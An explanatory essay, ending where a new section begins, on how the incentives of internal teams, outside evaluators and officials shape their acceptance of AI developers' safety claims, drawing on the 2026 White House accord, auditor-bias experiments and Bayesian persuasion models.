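# How the incentives of reviewers shape AI safety claims

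## Who accepts an AI safety claim, and what acceptance means

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. After testing, the company states that the risk is low enough to release the model, and somebody has to accept that statement. This might be a colleague on another team, an outside firm or a government official. Each of them has a stake in the decision, which may be a fee, a launch date, a reputation or sometimes a job.

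Accountants have long signed off company books, rating agencies have graded bonds and officials have approved drugs, and in each case people have asked whether the reviewer's own interests bias the verdict. The same concern applies to AI and raises two questions. Which safety claims do reviewers accept, given how accepting or refusing a claim affects them? And which claims do developers make, given that they have a fair idea of what reviewers will accept?

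A *safety claim* is a developer's statement, offered for acceptance, that a model or safeguard keeps a stated risk below a stated level. A *reviewer* is anyone whose acceptance of the claim the developer needs or seeks. The three kinds are internal reviewers, who work for the developer; third-party evaluators and auditors, who work for an outside organisation; and regulators, who act for a government.

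### One claim, from the test team to release

Suppose a company claims that its new model "does not give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon." Real claims are similar. In its report on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a nearly identical sentence as an example of what reviewers examine.

Nobody can check the claim yet, because "meaningful" help has not been defined by a number, a group of users or a baseline. A model could help by saving a trained virologist an afternoon or by getting a beginner past a step where beginners usually fail, and the second is far more worrying. Suppose the company decides that people with some university biology who use the model should beat similar people with a search engine by no more than five percentage points on a set of lab-planning tasks. The claim now has a stated risk and level,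 but whoever chose the tasks, the comparison group and the five points made a large decision, possibly before any reviewer was involved.

A limit like that would normally come from the company's *safety framework*, its published policy stating which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks typically have two stages. The company first assesses whether the model's capabilities cross a threshold linked to severe harm. If they do, the company adds safeguards, then assesses whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. So the weapons claim can be true either because the model lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but the safeguards keep users from getting it. Low test scores support the first explanation. For the second, a reviewer would want to see skilled people try to get around the safeguards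 and fail.

Each person who receives an AI safety claim can accept it, refuse it, *qualify* it (accept a narrower version) or *return* it (ask for more evidence before answering).

The head of the test team sees the safety claim first. In her results, people using the model scored four points higher than the search-engine group, which is under the limit. But the groups were small, and one tester noticed that rewording a question got a much better answer from the model. She can pass the result up as it stands, qualify it with "as tested, without special prompting", or ask for two more weeks of testing, which her manager won't like.

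An internal checker who had no part in the tests then compares what the team did with what the framework promised. He can return the claim if, for example, the team tested a different version from the one that will ship or recruited fewer people than planned. He is in a weaker position to object to the five-point limit itself, which senior management approved months ago.

An outside evaluator can check the claim in more ways. She can rerun the company's tests, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors mostly do this for results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold, as this one is. She can ask whether the tests measure the right thing, since a quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. She can also use her own methods, including trying to break the safeguards. Say she writes her own version of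 the tasks and finds a gap of six points.

A reviewer can refuse to endorse a safety claim, but unless a contract or a law provides otherwise, the company can still release the model. The company also partly controls who hears her doubts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

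By this point the company may have written a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The idea comes from safety engineering. Here the main claim would be the one about weapons. It would depend on smaller claims, such as that the tasks cover the steps that stop most people, that the participants resemble the people one would worry about, and that the safeguards still work when requests are reworded. Each smaller claim would be supported by test results and assumptions. This structure lets a reviewer challenge one part of the argument at a time. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults that reviewers look for, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety and leaving out contrary results. It also acknowledges that reviewing documents is limited because they describe the safeguards as the company designed them, and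 the running system may differ.

The last people in the company to review the claim are a board committee or the executive who decides on release. They read a summary, which may reduce the four points, the six points and the tester's discovery about rewording to a sentence or a footnote. A government official might also see the model. In the United States, a June 2026 order lets developers give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

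Even if all of these people say yes, they are agreeing to different things. The head of testing accepted a score, the checker accepted a procedure, the committee accepted a summary, and the evaluator, if she was eventually persuaded, accepted a narrower claim than the one she was shown. The sentence about biological weapons could well reach the public without anyone having judged whether it is true.

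### Evaluating, auditing, certifying and regulating

People in the field use these four words loosely, and a good deal hangs on which one applies.

To *evaluate* is to measure. An evaluation produced the four-point gap, and an evaluator can report that number and its uncertainty without giving a verdict. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them.

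To *audit* is to check a claim or a practice against criteria. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An auditor therefore needs a standard that has already been written, which an evaluator can do without. The internal checker who works from the framework is doing a small audit. An auditor may have no remit to question whether five points was a sensible limit.

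Audits also vary widely in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. As of early 2026, even a good audit still required readers to trust the company on quite a lot.

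To *certify* is to issue a mark that others rely on. Buyers of a certified product don't read the test report, which is convenient but means a careless certifier can do a lot of damage.

To *regulate* is to decide with legal force, so if a regulator refuses, the developer can't lawfully go ahead. Working for a government isn't enough to make someone a regulator in this sense. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies found safety problems which the developers then fixed. This testing was apparently useful, but it was evaluation rather than regulation because the findings didn't legally bind the developers.

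### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a very short document, gives the clearest picture of who reviews AI safety claims in the United States at the end of 2026. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to a news agency report in Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

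The signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits, without dates. The dates came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. The White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments, which line up with the four layers roughly like this:

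| Layer | What the companies committed to in September | Dates agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
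| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

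The September text named xAI, but the December list names SpaceX instead. Musk runs both. The companies set no deadlines for auditors.

The accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

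The invented claim would pass through the accord's structure easily enough, since the test team, the checker, the evaluator and the committee all have a place in it. The accord has no certifier or regulator, two of the four roles described in the last section. Zuckerberg said at the signing that auditors would check the companies' procedures and report back to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Trump also said that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, which would be a different sort of reviewer if it had legal powers.

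The auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This presumably means as the company intended. An auditor who confirmed that the invented company ran its tests properly and applied its five-point limit correctly would have done everything the accord requires, even if five points is far too many. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains more broadly that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

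The order of the dates makes this a bit worse, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards for controls are due. An auditor who starts in early January may have little to audit against except the developer's existing framework. Perhaps the better auditors will use that month to push for stricter standards. Whether they can depends partly on how independent they are of the company that hires them, and people in the field disagree about which auditors count as independent.

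### What counts as an incentive

The outside evaluator found a gap of six points, and the limit was five. Why might she still write that her results are "broadly consistent" with the company's, and sign?

Someone at the company may have offered her money to say it. That is a bribe, and both sides know they are exchanging money for a particular answer. Or she may have misread the scoring and never realised that her result was over the limit, which is incompetence. Or she may think, quite reasonably, that the groups are too small to tell four points from six. Another competent evaluator could look at the same data and reply that the result is still over the limit. This would be an honest disagreement about evidence, and there is a lot of room for those in AI. The Frontier Model Forum says that without technical standards, assessors design their studies inconsistently, which makes their results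 hard to compare.

An incentive is anything in the reviewer's position that makes one answer worse for her than the other. Her firm would like to review the next model too. Even if nobody mentions this and she is entirely sincere, she may find the point about small groups more convincing than she would have if it had counted against the client. Brundage and colleagues describe something similar inside companies, where safety teams come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can happen on time. This can happen without anyone being corrupt or bad at their job.

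A single verdict will rarely show whether incentives, incompetence or honest disagreement produced it, but a series of verdicts might. If reviewers judge similar evidence while the consequences of rejecting a claim change (a different party pays the reviewers, say, or the deadline moves), a shift in their verdicts points to the incentive. Incompetence should produce mistakes in both directions, and honest disagreement shouldn't depend on who is paying. The test is imperfect because a developer that chooses its own reviewer can look for one who is sincerely lenient or not very good. Every reviewer would then be honest, and the incentive would act on the developer that chose them.

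Incentives can also discourage acceptance of a claim. If the evaluator worked for a public agency instead, she would gain nothing when a useful model shipped on time, and newspapers would name her if somebody used it in an attack. She would then see the small groups as a reason to distrust the company's four points, and would send the claim back for another round of tests.

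## What each kind of mistake costs the reviewer

An evaluator whose firm hopes for repeat business and an evaluator at a public agency can favor opposite conclusions from the same test results, because they would lose different things by being wrong.

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. In a *false acceptance*, she accepts an untrue safety claim, and the company releases a model that helps beginners make weapons. In a *false rejection*, she rejects a true claim, and a harmless model sits unused for three months while the company tests it again. Better evidence makes both mistakes rarer. But once she has to decide with the evidence she has, she can make one mistake less likely only by making the other more likely.

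### The acceptance threshold

Suppose the reviewer thinks the claim is false with probability *p*. She loses *L* if she accepts a false claim and *D* if she rejects a true one. Both losses can include money, reputation, trouble at work and a bad conscience, and *L* also includes any damages a court might make her pay. For simplicity, we assume she loses nothing when she is right.

If she accepts the claim, her expected loss is *pL*. If she refuses it, her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*D*, because refusing is only a mistake when the claim is true. She does better by accepting when

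*pL* < (1 − *p*)*D*

which rearranges to

*p* < *D* / (*L* + *D*)

The fraction on the right is her *acceptance threshold*. She will accept a claim if the probability that it is false is no higher than this. Doctors use the same arithmetic to decide whether to treat a patient when they are unsure of the diagnosis.

The threshold can vary widely between reviewers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a false acceptance does 100 units of harm to society and a false rejection does 5. A reviewer who felt all of society's losses as her own would have a threshold of 5/105, or 4.8%. For the evaluator who wants to keep a client, *L* is only 10, because most of the harm from a bad model would fall on strangers, and *D* is 5, her loss if the client left. Her threshold is 5/15, or 33%. The public would blame the official for any harm, so his *L* is the full 100, but hardly anyone would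 blame him for a delay, so his *D* is 0.5. His threshold is 0.5/100.5, or about 0.5%.

| Whose losses count | *L* | *D* | Threshold | Verdict if *p* is 2% | Verdict if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100 | 5 | 4.8% | Accept | Refuse |
| Evaluator who would lose the client | 10 | 5 | 33% | Accept | Accept |
| Official who gets blame for harm but not for delay | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% | Refuse | Refuse |

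The evaluator and the official could agree completely about the evidence, down to the value of *p*, and still give opposite verdicts.

On a single claim, the lenient evaluator does more damage than the overcautious official. When *p* is 20%, accepting does society 20 units of damage on average and refusing does 4, so her acceptance does 16 units of avoidable damage. When *p* is 2%, accepting does 2 units and refusing does 4.9, so the official's refusal does only 2.9 units of avoidable damage. However, six such refusals do more damage than one such acceptance. If most of the claims that reach reviewers are probably true, an overcautious official could do more damage in total than a lenient evaluator.

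The evaluator's threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *D*. It would fall to 4.8% if a false acceptance harmed her ten times as much, or if a false rejection harmed her a tenth as much. Threatening her with penalties raises the harm from a false acceptance, while guaranteeing that she keeps the client whatever she writes reduces the harm from a false rejection. In theory, both methods work equally well.

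The simplifying assumption is probably too optimistic, because a company that dislikes refusals may drop her after a correct refusal as well as a mistaken one. She then loses 5 by refusing whether or not the claim is true, and does better by accepting whenever 10*p* is less than 5. Her threshold rises from 33% to 50%. In AI, a reviewer may lose access to the model instead of a fee, even when she is right. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

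Even a perfectly unselfish reviewer would need a threshold for accepting a claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that no hypothesis is ever completely verified, so anyone who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb test wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction before they went ahead, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

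Some of Rudner's opponents replied that a scientist should report the probability and let other people decide what to do. An AI evaluator could likewise report her six-point gap without giving a verdict. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability, which also takes judgement. The evaluator must already have decided that her tasks were good enough and her participants suitable. He seems right, but her interests can still influence a number less than a verdict, because readers can compare the number with their own thresholds.

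### Which mistakes people notice

If nobody ever connects a mistake with the reviewer, she suffers little beyond a guilty conscience. So *L* and *D* depend heavily on who finds out about each mistake, and when.

The developer notices a refusal the same day. It has a launch date to meet and a sales team waiting, and it can call the reviewer directly. It will often complain even if the refusal was correct, since it may sincerely believe its own claim. The people who would have benefited from the model complain much less. A patient whose illness the model might have caught earlier doesn't know that a review delayed the model. A false rejection may do a lot of harm in total, but the reviewer mostly hears about the harm to the developer.

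Developers don't complain about a false acceptance. The economist Canice Prendergast studied this problem in public agencies, and Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) illustrates it with a guilty suspect, who has no reason to point out that the police should have arrested him. An agency that relies on complaints to find its mistakes will therefore learn mostly about the ones that hurt the people complaining. Prendergast's *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) showed that officials may then give people what they ask for to avoid complaints. In his model, agencies sensibly respond to this leniency by ignoring some legitimate complaints and taking too long over decisions.

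Harm from a false acceptance may also arrive late. Suppose the evaluator would lose 100 if people traced a disaster to her while she was still in the job, but she sees only a one in ten chance of that happening. Her expected loss is 10, which is one way to get the *L* in her row of the table. She can make this estimate without being callous, because most people expect to be doing something else in five years.

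Drug reviewers face a similar imbalance. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) observe that anyone can see when the US Food and Drug Administration misses a deadline, whereas the damage that poor decisions do to its reputation is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to develop.

If a reviewer accepts a false claim about the risk of a rare catastrophe, the mistake may never come to light. Suppose a reviewer accepts a claim that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack, when the true chance is 1 in 100. In any given year, there is still a 99% chance that the model contributes to no such attack and the reviewer looks sensible.

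Reviewers may also be swayed by whether they can picture the people a mistake would hurt. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued that the victims of a bad audit are "statistical". Many investors might each lose a little money, but nobody can say in advance which ones. The auditor does, however, know the people at the client company whom an unfavorable report would hurt.

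This suggests that reviewers would lean towards acceptance. A strict official's caution still makes sense if harm from a product is sudden, public and easy to trace to his signature, which is the usual account of drug regulators. But officials can lean towards approval when the loudest critics are the companies. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled public-spirited officials who decide cases to keep interest groups quiet and mistakes hidden. An earlier version, *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behaviour*, explains that regulated firms publicise the quality of decisions that go against them, so officials who will soon need another job decide in the firms' favour more often. In data on US electricity regulation, shorter terms of office went with fewer reviews of companies' returns and higher household prices. This correlation across states fits the theory, but the states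 may differ in other ways.

An official reviewing a frontier AI model could face public criticism for either refusing or approving it. The developer has the money and the audience to publicise a refusal, while an attack using the model would be front-page news. Working for the government therefore doesn't determine whether the official will lean towards approval or refusal.

### Reading the evidence favourably

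So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows she is using a lenient threshold. She puts *p* at 20%, which is below her threshold of 33%, and accepts. She could also accept under society's strict 4.8% threshold if wanting to keep the client led her to read the evidence so generously that she put *p* at 4%. She would then say, truthfully, that she had applied a strict standard.

A larger penalty raises *L*, which should deter a reviewer who knows she is being lenient but may have little effect on one who believes the claim is almost certainly true.

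Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein thought that most bias in auditing was unconscious. Much of their evidence came from experiments about a lawsuit. Participants read the same depositions, police reports and doctors' reports about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and took the role of plaintiff or defendant. Each privately predicted what an impartial judge had awarded, then tried to negotiate a settlement with the other side. The plaintiffs predicted substantially larger awards than the defendants did, and pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle.

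The researchers then tried to get rid of the bias. They paid people for accurate predictions, which had no measurable effect. They had people write an essay arguing the other side's case, which didn't help either. They also described the bias to participants in detail and checked that they understood it. Participants became convinced that their opponents would be biased, but still didn't expect to be biased themselves.

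The bias did shrink substantially when people learned their role only after reading the case materials, and almost all the pairs then reached agreement quickly. So the role seems to affect how people take in evidence more than what they say about it afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this research in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and also attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information. They reported that debiasing the bargainers could reduce the number of failed negotiations, so "impossibility" may be a bit strong.

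Unlike plaintiffs and defendants, auditors are supposed to be impartial. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five short cases in which a company had proposed accounting that the rules didn't clearly allow or forbid. The researchers told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who were told they worked for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor.

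Eight percentage points isn't a huge effect, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations in the same cases was not statistically significant. But the nudge was about as weak as one could design, since there was no real client or fee, only a sentence saying who had hired them. The participants also had good reason to be on guard against bias, because the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

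This experiment doesn't show whether the auditors read the evidence differently or knowingly applied the standard they thought each job called for. The team ran a second experiment to try to separate the two, with 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent advising each. After advising their principals, the agents privately told the experimenters what they really thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their figure came within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of experts. The experts' valuation was $14 million, while the sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

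A reviewer who was slanting only her public statements should have stopped at this point, because honesty now paid better, but the agents didn't, or couldn't. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

The researchers paid some agents a flat fee, gave some a share in their principal's result and let others hope for further work that the principal could award. The type of incentive had no significant effect on these private valuations, and even the flat-fee agents favoured their own side. In public, agents hoping for further work were less likely than the others to endorse the principal's figure, but the alternative they suggested was usually even more favourable to their own side.

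A third experiment, with another 112 people on flat fees, varied how well agents knew their principals. Some agents never met their principals, some sat beside them, and some had a short chat with them first. The bias appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their principals seemed less biased, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

These results have limitations. The researchers acknowledge that nobody faced any punishment for a false report. The agents had also just taken a public position, so some may have repeated it in private to seem consistent. And $3 is a small reward for abandoning one's side. Still, a similar effect appears among experienced professionals using standard scoring tools. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists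 to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology study.

A reviewer of AI safety claims might be especially prone to this sort of bias because so much of the evidence is ambiguous. The bias can also grow over time. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) suggest in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that an auditor who allows a borderline practice one year may feel a need to justify that decision the next, and so allows something slightly worse. An evaluator who accepted a company's last model on thin evidence would find it awkward to reject the next one on equally thin evidence.

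### Do professional norms and reputation fix this?

Many accountants would say that this picture leaves out the professional consequences for an auditor who signs false accounts. She can lose her reputation, her licence and her colleagues' respect, and her firm can lose its clients. If these losses matter enough to her, her private *L* rises towards society's, and the threshold ends up roughly where it should be.

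King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, tested part of this reply with 44 pairs of students. In each round, a "manager" chose one of three amounts of an investor's money to steal, and an "auditor" guessed which. A higher guess meant a costlier audit that was more likely to catch the theft. The auditor earned most by guessing correctly, but didn't learn what undetected thefts had cost her until the end. When the two had no contact, auditors trustingly guessed the lowest amount in 42% of rounds.

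King then let some managers send messages promising to steal little, and show good behaviour in practice rounds where it cost them nothing. Trust rose to 68%, and the managers exploited it by stealing more. But when the auditors also got to know one another beforehand and heard that the group would learn who had run up the largest damages, trust fell to 48%. King concluded that loyalty to a professional group can neutralise the bias.

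His results are only partly encouraging. Even with the group pressure, auditors trusted their managers in 48% of rounds, while the managers deserved it in only 25%. Group pressure could also make auditors too suspicious. When managers couldn't send messages, auditors under group pressure guessed the highest level of theft in 49% of rounds, although managers chose it in only 34%. This is to be expected, because the group shamed people for missing theft but not for excessive suspicion. A profession that remembers only its false acceptances could likewise make the lenient evaluator act much like the strict official.

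Real colleagues may not push towards caution anyway. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues point out that an accounting firm may have good reason to protect its reputation while the individual auditor's career depends on getting along with one client. Andersen's internal Professional Standards Group was responsible for holding its auditors to high standards, but senior people at the firm overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

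Even a large potential disgrace may add little to the evaluator's *L* if it is unlikely to happen. If a scandal would mean a loss of 200 for her and the chance of exposure is 5%, it adds only 10 to her *L*. The chance would have to be 45% to raise her *L* from 10 to society's 100. Even this calculation may overstate the deterrent, because Moore, Tetlock and colleagues note that people choosing between a certain loss now and a possible larger loss later tend to risk the larger one, and refusing the client's claim brings the evaluator a certain loss.

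Reputation should do most to keep reviewers accurate when mistakes surface quickly, outsiders can trace them to a particular reviewer, and the people who choose reviewers want accurate ones. False rejections would have to surface too, or reviewers could protect their reputations by refusing everything. Brundage and colleagues hope that independent auditors will separate safety judgements from commercial incentives, and this seems most realistic for claims that the public tests soon after release. If an evaluator wrongly accepts a claim that a chatbot's safeguards still work when users reword their requests, users may prove her wrong within days. But if she wrongly accepts the claim about biological weapons, she could keep an excellent reputation for the rest of her career.

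## How developers fit their claims to the reviewer

The company writes the claim that the reviewer judges, chooses the tests behind it and decides when to ask for her verdict. It probably also knows how strict she is. If she refuses any claim that she thinks is at least 20% likely to be false, the company has little reason to submit such a claim. It can instead gather more evidence, claim less, or design a test with her threshold in mind.

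### A test designed to pass

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether someone can persuade a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds.

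The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows this, correctly works out that an implicated defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, and convicts. She therefore convicts 60 people while knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

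A developer can do the same with a safety test. Suppose that 30% of the models it might submit are unsafe, that both sides know this, and that the developer wants acceptance either way. Its best test passes every safe model and a share *q* of the unsafe ones. After a pass, the probability that the safety claim is false is

*p* = 0.3*q* / (0.7 + 0.3*q*)

The reviewer accepts if this is no higher than her acceptance threshold, *D*/(*L* + *D*), where *L* is her loss from a false acceptance and *D* her loss from a false rejection. The largest share of unsafe models that the developer can get past her is therefore

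*q* = (*D*/*L*) × (0.7/0.3)

up to a maximum of 1. For a reviewer who felt all of society's losses (*L* = 100, *D* = 5), this comes to 11.7%. For the cautious official (*L* = 100, *D* = 0.5), it is 1.2%.

For the evaluator who is afraid of losing her client (*L* = 10, *D* = 5), the formula gives 117%, which is capped at 100%. Her threshold is 33% and the starting risk is 30%, so she would accept the claim without any evidence. The developer can only lose by running a test that its model might fail, so it has no reason to run a useful one. The worst effect of a lenient reviewer may therefore be that nobody gathers the evidence.

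The reviewer who shares society's losses does surprisingly badly too. Out of 1,000 models, she accepts 700 safe ones and 35 unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones do 3,500 units of harm. Society would have lost the same amount if she had refused all 1,000, because it would have gone without 700 safe models worth 5 units each. The test therefore leaves society no better off, and the developer gets all the benefit. The official looked overcautious when the evidence was fixed, but here his strictness forces the developer to offer a much better test. The harm falls to 350 units, a tenth of what it was under the reviewer with the "correct" threshold.

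### When the test is less precise

The official's good result depends on a test that never fails a safe model, and AI developers don't have such a test. Suppose instead that the test gives a noisy score, and that the scores of safe and unsafe models form two overlapping bell curves with averages two standard deviations apart. The developer chooses the pass mark and reports only "pass" or "fail".

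The developer can meet society's threshold with a pass mark that 74% of safe models and 8.6% of unsafe ones would reach, but to satisfy the official it needs one that only 21% of safe models would reach. The table shows the share of models that pass and the harm to society per 1,000 models, including the loss from safe models that fail.

| Whose threshold | Precise test: safe / unsafe models accepted | Harm | Noisy test: safe / unsafe models accepted | Harm |
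|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100% / 11.7% | 3,500 | 74% / 8.6% | 3,500 |
| Evaluator who would lose the client | 100% / 100% | 30,000 | 100% / 100% | 30,000 |
| Official who gets blame for harm but not for delay | 100% / 1.2% | 350 | 21% / 0.24% | 2,850 |

The official still does slightly less harm than a reviewer who uses society's threshold, but nearly all the harm he does now comes from keeping safe models off the market. He would do more harm than that reviewer if, for example, only 3% of models were unsafe and his *D* were ten times smaller. He would then do about 3,600 units of harm, compared with 3,000 for the reviewer, who would accept everything.

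Showing the reviewer the score itself helps a lot. With 30% of models unsafe, a reviewer whose losses match society's would then choose her own pass mark and reduce the harm to about 2,400 units. The lenient evaluator would reduce it from 30,000 to about 5,800 if someone made the developer run the test. Most of the harm in her row occurs because she never sees a bad result.

The theory assumes that developers commit to a test in advance and report whatever comes out, which real developers don't do. Kamenica (2019) points out that the results stay the same if the persuader publicly chooses how much he will learn, then reveals only the findings he likes, as long as others can verify them. A reviewer who knows that a test took place can guess why she isn't seeing the result. In AI, however, she often doesn't know which tests the developer ran, so she may learn nothing from its silence. The theory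 therefore probably understates how much a developer can get her to accept.

### When to stop testing, and whether to apply

A company can also keep testing until the results look good enough, or give up. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this with drug approval in mind. In the model, the company pays for research that everyone can see, and gains the same amount from approval whether or not the drug is good. It abandons the drug once approval looks too unlikely to justify the cost of more research.

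If the company decides when to apply and the reviewer can only approve or reject, the company stops testing as soon as the evidence reaches her threshold. If she can keep asking for more research, she asks for a lot, since she isn't paying for it, and the company gives up on unpromising drugs sooner. She does better by announcing a standard before the research starts and sticking to it. She would set a more lenient standard than she would otherwise apply, because this keeps the company testing for longer, and both sides gain.

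Drug companies in the United States could originally sell a drug more or less when they liked, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent had killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained the power to demand more. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it gained further control over drug trials and could then set standards in advance.

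The best arrangement depends on how expensive research is and how much harm delay does. If research is free and delay is harmless, an announced standard leads to no mistakes, while letting the company decide when to apply leads to too many false acceptances. Henry and Ottaviani find that the ranking largely reverses when research is expensive or delay is harmful. Companies then abandon too many good drugs under any arrangement, but they abandon the fewest if they can decide when to apply. A reviewer who ignores the company's gains also sets too harsh a standard.

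This result is a weak defense of voluntary review of AI models, where the developer decides when it has tested enough, even though testing is expensive and delays matter. Henry and Ottaviani measure welfare by adding up the gains and losses of the company and the reviewer, so the public's losses count only if the reviewer feels them, and an evaluator who wants to keep her client feels very few of them.

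In both theories, the two sides start with the same information. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, more realistically assumes that the company knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can submit the product, run another public experiment or withdraw. Companies with the most favorable private information and early results tend to submit first, and those with the worst products drop out. The regulator can't distinguish products that just meet her standard from those that just miss it, so the quality of what she approves is often exactly her minimum.

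The regulator's mistakes then depend on which firm applies. A small firm that finds testing expensive is unlikely to keep testing for years unless it believes in its drug, so the regulator trusts it more and approves more of its bad drugs. When a large firm takes just as long, she wonders why it didn't apply earlier. Carpenter and Ting therefore predicted that mistaken approvals would be rarer for larger firms after long testing and more common for them after short testing.

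They checked this against FDA decisions, using two signs of a mistaken approval: serious changes to a drug's label afterwards (196 drugs) and withdrawal in another rich country (1,071 drugs). Among drugs with long testing times from the larger firms, mistaken approvals did become rarer as firm size increased. The evidence on short testing times is weak, because the one statistically significant result came from only 18 drugs. They didn't test false rejections, since nobody knows which rejected drugs would have worked.

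Of the 16,723 drugs in their data that had reached human trials, companies submitted only 2,789 to the FDA, so much of the selection happened before the regulator saw anything. If a reviewer of AI safety claims accepts nearly all of them, we likewise can't tell from that rate alone whether she is lenient or so strict that developers don't bring her doubtful ones.

### Fitting a claim without lying

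A developer that expects a reviewer to refuse can also change the claim instead of the model, without writing anything false. It can do this in at least five ways, all of which also have legitimate uses.

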